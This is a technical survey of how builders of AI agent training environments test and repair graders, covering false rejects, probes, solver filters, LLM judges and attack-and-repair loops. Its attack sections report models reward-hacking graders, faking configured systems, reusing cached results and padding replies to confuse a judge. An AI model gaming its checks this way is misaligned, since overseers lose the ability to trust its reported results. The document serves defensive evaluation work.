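When several failed attempts give the same answer, the grader's stored answer may be wrong, because independent mistakes would normally differ. If mistakes were spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, four failed attempts would all agree only once in 8,000 cases. But attempts by one model are not independent. In a K2 Team materials-science task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 when converting GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹, and the grader was right to reject them. Agreement is therefore a reason to check the stored answer, but not proof that it is wrong.

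Agreement between different models is stronger evidence that a grader is faulty. In the software-rebuilding benchmark, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor the specification never defined. In another case, four solutions agreed, but the reference was correct. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring its area, and the grading code had not. Changing the reference value would have been the wrong repair, because the fault was a mismatch between these two programs.

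In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) don't consider a single failed attempt enough evidence of a grader error. They exclude attempts in which the setup or environment failed, and treat attempts that reach the step limit as inconclusive.

Pass rates on five Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50% after Buchanan and colleagues made repairs, mainly to the graders. Agents had often been producing valid solutions that the original graders rejected.

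### False rejects in tests that people wrote

Human-written graders also reject correct work. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had already filtered for quality. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. Another 18.8% had tests for functions missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

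The 59.4% figure applies only to those 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers found 249 (34.1%). For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main problem the engineers chose most often was inadequate tests, which let incorrect work pass. For about another quarter, it was overly strict tests, missing requirements or a misleading instruction. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to Rajan, a later version of the benchmark repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks.

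OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, and that the description, code and tests don't always match. Pipelines that mine merged changes inherit this problem even when people wrote every test. Having a model write new tests may not solve it, since 61.9% of the repair tests in one of Rajan's experiments failed on the correct fix.

Graders can also reject correct work when model-written instructions don't match the reference fix. Rajan compared rewarded patches for SWE-smith tasks with the reference fixes and found 15 that followed the model-written issue more closely than the reference did. A grader that required the reference's exact behaviour would have rejected those patches for following the instructions.

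## Checking an environment by running it

Running an environment reveals many of the faults described in the last two sections before anyone reads its code. Some checks need far more computation than others. Running a grader on a stored state takes seconds, while *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang et al.) reports an average of 4.1 million input tokens for one attempt at a task. A pipeline should therefore start with the checks that need the least computation and send only the environments that pass to a solver, an agent that tests the task by attempting it.

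### Building and resetting the world

The first check builds the environment from nothing, starts its services and confirms that they respond. It catches missing packages, crashes and port conflicts. The second check resets the environment and compares the result with the first build. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, a model writes a program that fills the databases and files. The pipeline runs this program twice and keeps the environment only if both runs produce the same state and every website and service works. The same comparison would catch the problem in Chae and colleagues' copied websites, where unseeded random data made stored answers out of date.

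Two runs catch a fault reliably only if it appears most of the time. A fault that appears in a fraction q of runs shows up at least once in n runs with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a service fails to start in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing the failure is 19% with two runs, 41% with five and 57% with eight. Reflection's five runs and Xiaomi's eight will therefore catch frequent failures but miss many rare ones.

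A world that builds and resets perfectly can still make its task impossible, because neither check involves the task.

### The starting state and the reference solution

The next two checks test the minimum condition, that the grader returns 0 on the untouched state and 1 after the reference solution. Both are needed because a grader that always returns 0 passes the first check, and one that always returns 1 passes the second.

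Models often write graders that reject everything when they have no reference solution to test against. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks from the instruction and the environment alone, then ran the graders on 4,993 hidden submissions. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid submissions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records analysed in detail, graders that rejected every submission caused 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections. Running one correct solution through each of these graders would have exposed the fault.

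In one of their cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader for a banking task with a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless query the task allowed. The model wrote a test with a correct solution, but the test failed because the model had already used its budget of 20 runs in the environment. It noted that its validation was incomplete and submitted the grader anyway, and the grader rejected all nine valid solutions. A pipeline can prevent this by reserving runs for the reference solution and refusing any grader that has not accepted it.

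A grader that returns 0 at the start and 1 after the reference solution can still accept wrong results. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), a collection of 4,504 generated tool-use tasks, includes one in which a customer named Sarah wants a Swedish massage. The grader checks for a booked appointment with her name and that service. It passes both tests, but it would also return 1 if the agent booked Sarah three other treatments in addition to the massage.

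### Submitting bad answers

To find loose graders, a builder has to submit work that should fail. The K2 Team's battery for science tasks has five kinds of bad answer, and each must score 0. Here is the battery applied to the shop's receipt, which should contain order 1042 and a refund of 40.00:

| Kind | Example | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | a file with no text | The grader checks only that the file exists |
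| Malformed | `refund is 40.00` | An error while reading the file counts as a pass |
| Truncated | `{"order": 1042, "refu` | The same, or a search for "1042" in the text |
| Wrong | `{"order": 1042, "refund": 4.00}` | The grader doesn't compare the amount |
| Partly correct | `{"order": 1042}` | The grader checks only some requirements |

*K2-Horizon* recommends this check because a grader run only on the reference answer is untested. The battery adds the equivalent of about five grader runs. For tasks with partial credit, a partly correct answer may earn some credit, so the builder should require the intended partial score instead of 0.

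Yin and colleagues used a larger set, with an average of 15 invalid and 7 valid submissions per task. Before using it, they audited the original graders from seven benchmarks and dropped 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed faults. The dropped tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A submission that causes the tests to be skipped is therefore worth adding to the battery for software tasks.

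Their audit also looks for pairs of submissions that give the grader identical information but should receive opposite verdicts. The confirmation rule in *τ-bench* creates such pairs. An attempt that asked the customer to confirm and one that didn't can leave the database in the same state, so no change to the code that compares databases can tell them apart.

### Small changes to a correct result

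Bad answers in a standard set of tests tend to be obviously bad. A harder test starts from the correct result and changes one thing. The grader should return 1 if the result is still correct after the change and 0 if it isn't.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested the grader for *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps. The grader compares each action that changes data with a stored reference sequence. The researchers altered the reference actions in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked that the grader accepted the valid versions and rejected the invalid ones.

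In the shop, suppose the grader compares the final database with the one that the reference solution left, and the cancellation tool records the time:

```python
def verdict(edit):
    after = copy.deepcopy(reference)
    edit(after)
    return grade(before, after)

def short_refund(db):
    db["gift_cards"][7]["balance"] -= Decimal("0.01")

def extra_cancellation(db):
    db["orders"][1043]["status"] = "cancelled"

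def later_time(db):
    db["orders"][1042]["cancelled_at"] = "09:31"

assert verdict(short_refund) == 0
assert verdict(extra_cancellation) == 0
assert verdict(later_time) == 1
```

The first two assertions hold, but the third fails because the grader requires the exact minute when the reference solution ran. Every agent would fail this task, even though the grader meets the minimum condition on the stored states and rejects every bad answer.

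When an audit changes a number in a correct output, the most informative changes are close to the grader's tolerance. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a first audit with obvious changes, which the grader handled well, and then a harder one. The harder audit changes one number by 0.5 to 10 times the tolerance, including 0.99 and 1.01 times. It also submits the correct output for a different hidden test case, and an output computed with a value from the public example in place of a hidden one, which is similar to what a program that hard-codes the public example would produce. The grader was wrong in 9 of 1,200 cases. In six of these, it rejected a valid 3D surface that was divided into different triangles from the reference. The geometry was the same, but the grader compared sampled points.

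Some graders can't detect a wrong value because they check the agent's outputs only against each other. In the shop, such a grader would compare the amount on the receipt with the amount credited, and accept 4.00 for both even if that amount was wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several applications, had 135 accepted final graders, 76 of which referred only to values computed during the run. Its developers replaced those values with stored correct ones. They also altered values inside the workflows as a test. Checks on later steps caught 4,711 of the altered values, the final graders caught 823, and differences in what the workflow wrote revealed 6,394. The other 5,929, about a third of the total, triggered nothing. Some of these may have been harmless, but the results show that a final grader can miss many altered values in a long task.

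Changes to a reference still leave the agent's route and overall approach the same, so *UI-Mate* describes two probes. One turns a successful state into a plausible but wrong one, which the grader must reject. The other builds a different legitimate result, which the grader must accept. Any task the Hy Frontier Team repairs must meet the minimum condition and pass both probes again.

In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, task writers decide whether each submission should pass before they run the grader, and a second person reviews those labels without seeing the grader's output. Someone who saw an unexpected verdict first might be tempted to change the label to match it. The graders accepted all 85 alternative solutions in the benchmark's audit, but 80 of those came from one type of task, in which the agent chooses between two simulation programs.

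A builder can also test the set of probes itself. Yin and colleagues alter one check in the grader, rerun all the submissions, and require at least one verdict to change. In the shop, they might replace the refund check with `True`. If every verdict stays the same, no submission tests the refund, and the builder should add one that does.

Froger and colleagues note that these tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that an altered reference may look nothing like a real attempt. The researchers therefore labelled 450 real attempts by hand. Their grader agreed with the labels in 98% of cases, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were true successes. An LLM judge given all the criteria at once agreed in 72% of cases, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were true successes. Even so, when the researchers trained an agent with an early version of their grader, the agent learned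 to fill its replies with tangled template code that confused the model assessing the text, a tactic few builders would anticipate.

### Letting a solver attempt the task

Real attempts also show whether an agent that sees only the instruction can succeed, which none of the earlier checks can do. *Endless Terminals* keeps a task if OpenAI's o3 solves it at least once in 16 attempts. This filter also removes many tasks whose tests check for something that isn't in the instruction.

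The filter removes sound tasks as well. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of attempts, the task survives n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the same formula as for intermittent faults:

| Solver's success rate | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | nearly 100% |

With 16 attempts, the filter discards almost half of the sound tasks that the solver completes 5% of the time. With DeepSeek's 100 attempts, it keeps nearly all of them. To keep a sound task with 95% probability, a builder needs roughly 3/s attempts, where s is the solver's success rate on that task. That is 59 attempts at a 5% success rate and 299 at 1%.

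The pipeline needs less computing than these numbers suggest because it can stop at the first success. A task that the solver completes half the time needs two attempts on average. Most of the computing goes to tasks that the solver never completes, so quick checks that remove broken tasks early reduce the total. A stronger solver also reduces it by raising s. Some failures come from the infrastructure rather than the task, and the K2 Team never counts these as evidence of difficulty.

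The larger weakness is false accepts. A grader that accepts anything always survives, because the first attempt passes. Somewhat loose graders often survive too. By the same formula, an impossible task whose grader wrongly accepts 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of surviving 16 attempts and a 99% chance of surviving 100. Raising the number of attempts keeps more hard tasks and more faulty ones, and the success count doesn't distinguish between them.

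*Endless Terminals* sets no upper limit on the success rate of the tasks it keeps, and o3 solved about half of them in all 16 attempts. Most of those are probably easy, but a grader that accepts everything would produce the same result.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) addresses the related problem of solvers that exploit the grader. The solver's instructions forbid fabricating outputs or writing code for the specific tests, because the pipeline would record a pass obtained that way as proof that the task is solvable. Instructions alone are weak protection, so a person or an automated reviewer still has to read the successful attempts.

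The same pipeline runs solvers with different information. In an early check, the solver may consult the reference solution, so its success shows that the environment works but not that the instruction is sufficient. The solver could have taken a file name or format from the reference that the instruction omits. A later "blind" solver receives only the original instruction, so its success shows that the instruction is sufficient.

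### Difficulty bands

A pipeline can measure the success rate on each task, rather than look for a single success, and keep only the tasks whose rate falls within a chosen range. An upper limit below 100% removes tasks whose graders accept everything, and a lower limit above zero removes tasks whose graders reject everything.

Prime Intellect sets this up as a loop between two agents. A synthesizer, the model GLM-5.1, writes a simple task with a database, tools, a reference solution and a grader. A solver, GPT-5 mini, then attempts it 20 times. If it succeeds in at least 80% of attempts, the synthesizer extends the task with more data, extra conditions or irrelevant tools, and aims for the next band. If the rate misses the band, the synthesizer revises the task and tries again. Each family of tasks has five tiers:

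| Tier | Target success rate | GPT-5 mini, average | GLM-5.1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–100% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 60–80% | 75.7% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 40–60% | 60.1% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 20–40% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 0–20% | 25.1% | 79.2% |

The difficulty bands reflect one solver's results. GLM-5.1 solves most tasks in the hardest tier, with a median success rate of 98%, so it has little left to learn from the collection. Prime Intellect acknowledges this and plans to use a stronger solver.

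Twenty attempts also give only a rough estimate of the rate. A task with a true rate of 30%, in the middle of the fourth band, lands inside the band 78% of the time. A task with a true rate of 45%, which is too easy, still lands inside 41% of the time, so a synthesizer that keeps trying will eventually get one into the band by chance. This may partly explain why the averages for the last three tiers are slightly above their bands.

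A synthesizer that has to lower the success rate can do it by making the request unclear. In one tier-2 task, a customer at a spa asks for a "gentle massage, nothing too hard on the pressure". GLM-5.1 failed about a third of its attempts, nearly always by booking a massage listed as medium pressure. Prime Intellect counts this as a mistake, but medium pressure is arguably not "too hard". The printed request also gives the budget as 200 dollars, while the task description gives it as 195. If the grader enforces the lower figure, it rejects an agent that spends 198. Checking that the success rate falls within a band doesn't separate such faults from real difficulty, so the loop rewards both.

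The first tier has no upper limit, so a grader that accepts everything passes, and the synthesizer may carry that grader's loose checks into the harder tiers. The hardest band extends down to 0, so it does not rule out an instruction that no agent can satisfy.

*K2-Horizon* describes a two-part filter for search questions. A strong model without search tools must fail all eight attempts, which suggests that the question can't be answered from memory. An agent with search must then succeed at least once in eight attempts, but its success rate over the first four must stay below a ceiling for that level of difficulty. However, a question that the model answers from memory 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of passing the memory test.

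### Five gates for one task

Wang and colleagues combine several of these checks. Each of their tasks requires the agent to use the simulated computer's graphical interface, command line and tool servers. Six agents attempt every candidate, drawn from 18 combinations of three open models and six scaffolds, and three of them receive a hint. The candidate then has to pass five gates:

| Gate | Requirement | Revisions per accepted task | Test score without the gate |
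|---|---|---|---|
| Judge consistency | The grading code, an LLM judge and an agent that inspects the computer agree on all six attempts | 1.09 | 22.6 |
| Initial unsatisfaction | The grader returns 0 on the untouched computer | 0.05 | 24.1 |
| Solvability | At least one attempt succeeds, and each success uses all the required interfaces | 1.16 | 29.3 |
| Difficulty | The three agents without hints don't all succeed | 0.39 | 26.4 |
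| Counterfactual probe | The inspecting agent keeps its verdict when told that the opposite is true | 0.18 | 27.9 |

A candidate that fails a gate goes back to the generating model with evidence of the failure, and the revised version has to pass all five gates again. In the surge protector task described earlier, all three kinds of judgement agreed on six attempts and only one agent, which had been given a hint, succeeded, so the pipeline labelled the task hard.

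The last gate is unusual because it tests the inspecting agent. Language models tend to change their answers when contradicted, and the pipeline uses the agent's findings to revise the grading code. An agent that drops a correct verdict when challenged could cause the pipeline to revise the code incorrectly.

The gates are imperfect. Three attempts give only a rough difficulty label, since a task that agents solve half the time has an even chance of being labeled hard. If only an agent given hints solved the task, the instruction alone may not be enough to solve it. GLM-5.2 both generates the tasks and acts as the inspecting agent, so a misreading it makes in both roles could pass the consistency gate. The finished graders agreed with the majority of several model judges on 95 of 100 sampled attempts, but no people took part in that comparison.

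To measure each gate's effect, Wang and colleagues removed one gate at a time, generated new training examples and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The last column of the table gives the model's average score over four tests. It scored 31.9 with all five gates and 22.3 without any training. One of the tests uses tasks they generated themselves. On the other three, the model trained with all five gates still did best, scoring 35.3 compared with 28.8 to 33.7 when one gate was removed.

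These differences probably overstate the effect of individual gates. The starting-state gate led to one revision per 20 accepted tasks, yet removing it lowered the score by almost eight points. Unless the gate also rejected many candidates outright, changing so few tasks should not matter that much. Some of the drop may come from ordinary variation between sets of generated data or between training runs. The starting-state check is worth running even without this result, because it uses negligible resources.

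### A checklist

A builder could run these steps in order and discard or repair an environment at the first failure:

1. Build the environment twice from nothing, reset it once, and confirm that all three states match and every service responds.
2. Run the grader five times on the untouched state. It must return 0 each time. Run each of its checks separately too, and look into any that already pass, apart from those that protect existing data.
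3. Run the reference solution five times through the agent's own tools, each time in a fresh copy. The grader must return 1 each time.
4. Submit empty, malformed, truncated, wrong and partly correct work. All of it must score 0, or the intended partial score.
5. For every requirement in the instruction, break that requirement alone in a correct result. The grader must return 0. For numbers, go just past the tolerance.
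6. Submit at least two correct results that differ from the reference, one in form and one in method. Both must score 1.
7. Disable each check in the grader in turn and repeat steps 4 and 5. If no verdict changes, add a submission that tests that check.
8. Give a strong solver only what the trained agent will see, and allow up to 60 attempts, stopping at the first success. Leave out attempts that the infrastructure spoiled. Read the successful attempt before counting it.
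9. Run the model that will be trained at least 16 times. Inspect the grader if every attempt passes, and the instruction and stored answer if every attempt fails.
10. After any repair, start again from step 1.

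## Reviewing, attacking and repairing graders

The checks in the previous section all rely on supplied right or wrong answers, so they can't show whether the tests match the instruction or whether they would accept a wrong solution that nobody thought to submit. Developers therefore have models read graders to find mismatches and attack them to find wrong solutions that pass. Models also write many of the repairs. Because models make mistakes in all of this work, a pipeline should confirm a model's verdict on a grader by running code wherever it can.

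### Reading the grader

Fixed rules come first, such as the K2 Team's text patterns for detecting fake test scripts. A judge comes next, such as the one the team added to read the grading script and its log.

*K2-Horizon* also describes a judge that reads the record of a solver's attempt at a task after the environment has passed the fail-to-pass check. The judge scores the task on five dimensions, including whether the environment was ready, whether it had every package it needed and whether the grader was sound. It can lower a score only if it finds one of 18 listed failure patterns, such as tests that never run or a solver that searches without editing anything. A fixed rule then uses the scores to keep the task, give it less weight or reject it. The list stops the judge from marking a task down on a vague impression, but a fault that isn't on the list may go unreported.

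When the judge finds that the instruction and the grader don't match, the K2 Team repairs the task. If the grader is faulty, the team changes it to fit the instruction. If the instruction is unclear, a model writes up to two new versions based on the solver's attempt, and the pipeline keeps one only if it leaks nothing and a new solver run scores higher. A higher score alone is weak evidence that the instruction is clearer, because giving away part of the solution also raises the score.

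Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* describes two reviews in which judges read a software task without running it. In the first, they check that the instruction asks for a definite change without revealing the solution, that the tests match the instruction and accept other correct implementations, and that the reference fix contains no hard-coded answers. Reflection rewrites the instructions it can repair and reviews them again.

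The second review is stricter and covers three questions. Can a solver work out every tested requirement from the instruction and the visible code? Do the tests enforce the requested behaviour? Do they reject trivial or incomplete implementations? Each question goes to three separate model calls, and one negative answer is enough to reject the task. The judges don't see the reference solution, which guards against the "solution fixation" that Tu and colleagues describe.

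This strictness also removes sound tasks. If each of the nine calls wrongly rejected a sound task 5% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the review would discard 37% of the sound tasks. But it also catches more faults. If one call noticed a certain fault 40% of the time, at least one of three independent calls would notice it 78% of the time. Calls to the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both effects are probably smaller. Reflection started with several million tasks and could accept the loss, but a builder with a few hundred might prefer a majority vote.

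Two more of Reflection's judges can run code. The ambiguity judge looks for tests that accept only some of the reasonable readings of an instruction. Where practical, it writes another implementation that follows the instruction and shows that the grader rejects it. The verifier-strength judge lists the requirements before it opens the hidden tests, then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail. It also tries to write incomplete solutions that pass, using only information a solver could have. Either judge can support the problems it reports with a program that someone else can run, which makes these judges more trustworthy than ones that only read.

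### Attacking the grader

An attacking agent is given a task and asked to earn the reward without doing the work. Reflection built such an agent for terminal tasks, gave it a list of known types of reward hacking and removed every task that it hacked.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five collections of terminal tasks. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) attacked the tasks without seeing the grading code. They earned the reward in 4,848 attempts, and an LLM judge classed 75% of these as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The hacks affected 409 tasks (22%), including 238 from Shen and colleagues' set of generated tasks. People checked the first 49 affected tasks and found no false alarms. The check covered only hacks that the judge had reported, so it doesn't show how many the judge missed.

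One task asked for a virtual screen that works at three resolutions. The attackers found three unrelated ways to make the system look configured when it wasn't. Blocking one would have left the other two open, so a builder who repairs a grader after an attack should attack it again.

An attack that earns the reward can be a correct solution, so a pipeline that counted every passing attack as a hack would discard sound tasks. Rajan had a model attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted a patch as a hack only if it behaved differently from the correct fix on some input. When Rajan gave the model the first 30 lines of the correct fix, labelled as the patch it must not submit, 6 of its 141 passing patches matched that fix. Without those lines, 28 of 91 did. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct fix, and the model may also have memorized some fixes.

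A failed attack shows only that one attacker could not beat the grader. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat more than twice as many of the 49 tasks as the older Claude Sonnet 4. Even a strong attacker may miss some loose graders, because it looks for shortcuts and may never submit an answer that is slightly wrong. Rajan tested this on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters. An agent given up to an hour per task beat none of the 61 that finished. A program then altered the reference outputs of 40 tasks in known ways, such as scaling them or replacing values, and found five loose graders. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table whose other results were missing. Builders should therefore test a grader with altered results, which needs no model, as well as attack it.

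### Testing the repairs

When a grader accepts a wrong patch, the obvious repair is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks and first ran each one on the correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. A closer look at six such tests found ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong import path or a check that expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding any of these tests to a grader would have made the task impossible.

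An LLM judge then voted on whether each new test would block the wrong patch it targeted, and Rajan checked the votes by running the tests. Across four versions of the procedure, this could settle 61 of the judge's claims that a test worked, and 30 of those claims were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the correct fix, and in the other 16 it passed on both patches, so it didn't block the wrong one.

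Three of the four versions ran each test on the correct fix before the judge saw it, which Rajan calls the gate. This removed the first type of error, but the judge was still wrong on 16 of the 42 claims (38%) that could be checked by running code. In the version without the gate, the judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks had been fixed, but running the code confirmed only one. The sample is small, and models from one family wrote the attacks, wrote the tests and judged them. Still, the judge's verdicts were too unreliable to decide which tests to keep.

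The resulting rule is to keep a new test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Suppose the shop's cancellation tool should refuse every order that isn't pending. The existing test tries shipped order 1050, and a wrong patch passes by refusing only that order. A model proposes four more tests:

| Proposed test | Correct fix | Wrong patch | Keep the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
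| The tool refuses shipped order 1051 | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| The tool refuses shipped order 1050 | Passes | Passes | No, it blocks nothing |
| The refusal says "Already shipped" | Fails | Fails | No, it rejects correct work |
| The test loads a module that doesn't exist | Error | Error | No, it never runs |

The program that applies the rule has to stop when something goes wrong. In three of Rajan's four versions, the test writer worked from a results file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 wrong patches it was given were not the ones Rajan had verified. When only parts of a patch fitted, a separate script applied those parts, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message.

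Rajan later applied the rule to training data. Of 324 rewarded SWE-smith patches that models had judged wrong, 290 got a confirmed test. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

Models still had to decide which patches were wrong, and they sometimes disagreed. In Rajan's first batch, 169 patches differed from the correct fix on a case the issue described, and one model judged 60 of them wrong. A second model agreed on 56 of those and judged another 32 wrong. Rajan let the first review dismiss differences found by running the code but not add new ones, which limits the harm from a wrong judgment.

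Under this rule, the pipeline checks each new test against only one correct fix, so it can keep a test that rejects other correct solutions. Suppose the fix refuses an order with the message "Order is not pending", and a new test requires that exact message. The correct fix passes and the wrong patch fails, so the pipeline keeps the test, which then rejects any solution that words the message differently. Catching this takes at least one more correct solution with a different message.

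### Attack and repair in rounds

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* combines attack and repair in a loop that collects several correct solutions. The researchers wanted to know whether a weaker model, given enough rounds, could protect a grader from a stronger one. For terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna did the hardening, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the results. The loop works like this:

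1. The pipeline moves the grader into its own container. It runs the reference solution to see which files change, and from then on copies only a list of expected files to the grader.
2. The weaker model attacks, with up to three attempts per round. It may read the grading code, which makes up for some of its weakness.
3. If an attempt earns the reward, a judge decides whether it was a hack.
4. A second agent repairs the grader, the agent's container or the list of files.
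5. The repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer looks for weakened tests, every known correct solution must still pass, and a new solver that sees only the instruction must succeed. If a check fails, the repairing agent gets the evidence and tries again.
6. The next round attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

The table shows how often attempts by Claude Opus 5 earned the reward on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

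| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate container only | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with a list of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader to its own container accounts for more than two thirds of the drop in attack success rate from 69.9% to 12.1%. The move barely affects an attacker who can read the grading code, who still succeeds in 63.1% of attempts after the loop. Agents in training normally can't see the code, but they receive a reward thousands of times and may learn from it what the grader checks. Their success rate could therefore be between 12.1% and 63.1%.

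GPT-5.6 Sol judged which rewarded attacks were hacks, so any hack it mistook for honest work would make these numbers look better. The study also ran only three attacks of each type on each task. Across its three sets of tasks, Opus 5 could beat 295 graders without help at first, and 201 of them resisted all three attacks afterwards. An attack that works 20% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 201 are probably still vulnerable.

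The checks on each repair are essential. Without them, Opus 5's unaided attacks succeeded even less often, 7.5% of the time, but its honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time. Most of the drop in honest success appeared within two rounds. In one task, where the agent had to write a command-line image classifier, a repair narrowed the list of copied files. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the new solver's program failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list, so the repairing agent put the file back.

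Repeated rounds also worked better than a single repair. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each grader and repaired it once, with the same checks, unaided attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time, compared with 12.1% after the full loop. A set of tasks on speeding up programs for graphics processors shows why. One repair made the grader check every result during the timed runs. The next attack computed a result once and reused it, since the input never changed, so the following repair supplied a new input for each run.

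A builder may not need all 15 rounds. After five, unaided attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time, close to the final rate, although the success rate for attackers with the grading code kept falling until the end.

The loop was less effective on generated tasks. The researchers hardened 155 tasks by Shen and colleagues that were known to be hackable. Opus 5's unaided success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. Its honest success rate fell by five percentage points and Gemini's by eight, so some repairs probably rejected correct work.

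Hardening cost an estimated $1.65 per generated task, not counting some of the judge's calls, which is almost as much as the $2 to $4 that Noronha and colleagues report for generating one. Dropping hacked tasks, as Reflection does, is probably better when tasks are cheap and plentiful. Repair makes more sense for tasks that are hard to replace, such as those mined from real projects.

### Writing a grader from the task alone

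Many real requests come with no grader and no reference solution. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested whether a coding agent can write a grader from the instruction and the starting state alone. It saw no official tests and no attempts. They gave the agent three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence that the grader will receive when it runs. If the stored data and the agent's words conflict, the data decide. In the shop, the balance of the gift card would show whether the refund happened, whatever the agent told the customer. If no evidence bears on a requirement, the grader leaves it unchecked.
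- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations. It covers duties that an instruction may omit, such as asking for confirmation before a refund. The agent uses it only when the grader can read the conversation.
- Nine general principles. One is to make each check as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong.

The pipeline runs the finished grader on work known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. If the grader crashes or accepts that work, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the grader.

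To measure the results, the researchers compared each grader's verdicts with those of the benchmark's official grader, after excluding tasks where the official grader failed their checks. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A grader that never delivers a verdict counts as wrong. The same model, GLM-5.2, wrote all the graders in this table:

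| Benchmark | Tasks | OpenCode, a coding scaffold | Best of seven scaffolds without the added help | Veritas (OpenCode with the help) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The help raised agreement on all four benchmarks. It also raised the score of Claude Code, another scaffold, from 0.24 to 0.59 on Terminal-Bench, higher than Veritas's score. The scaffold therefore matters a good deal even when the model stays the same.

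Zhang and colleagues developed the method on tasks from the first two benchmarks, so the results on the last two better indicate how well it would work on new tasks. If half the submissions were correct and a grader accepted half of them, a κ of 0.465 would mean it gave the right verdict 73% of the time. Real attempts may be harder to grade, because the researchers made most of the wrong submissions by cutting short or damaging a correct one. A grader this inaccurate shouldn't set rewards without further checks.

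The scaffolds without the added help often failed to produce a working grader for complex environments. When they did produce one, it erred mainly by rejecting correct work, as Yin and colleagues also found. A builder without a reference solution should therefore get one before training.

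## How much is rejected, and how many defects remain

A pipeline's rejection rate is the share of candidate environments it discards, and its residual defect rate is the share of accepted environments that are still faulty. Developers publish rejection rates far more often, because a program can count rejections from the pipeline's logs, while counting the remaining defects means finding faults that every check missed.

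### Why a high rejection rate proves little

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 candidate environments, half of them sound. Its first check accepts 95% of the sound candidates and 20% of the faulty ones, which gives 4,750 sound and 1,000 faulty environments. The check rejects 42.5% of the candidates, and about 17% of the environments it accepts are faulty.

A second gate with the same pass rates removes most of these if its mistakes are independent of the first gate's. But the unsound candidates that survive one gate are the ones that are hard to catch. If both gates are LLM judges from the same model family, the second might pass 60% of the remaining unsound candidates instead of 20%:

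| Stage | Sound | Unsound | Share of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| After the first gate | 4,750 | 1,000 | 17% |
| After an independent second gate | 4,513 | 200 | 4% |
| After a second gate with similar blind spots | 4,513 | 600 | 12% |

A builder should therefore choose gates that detect different faults. For example, submitting bad answers would expose a grader that accepts everything, but a second solver would not.

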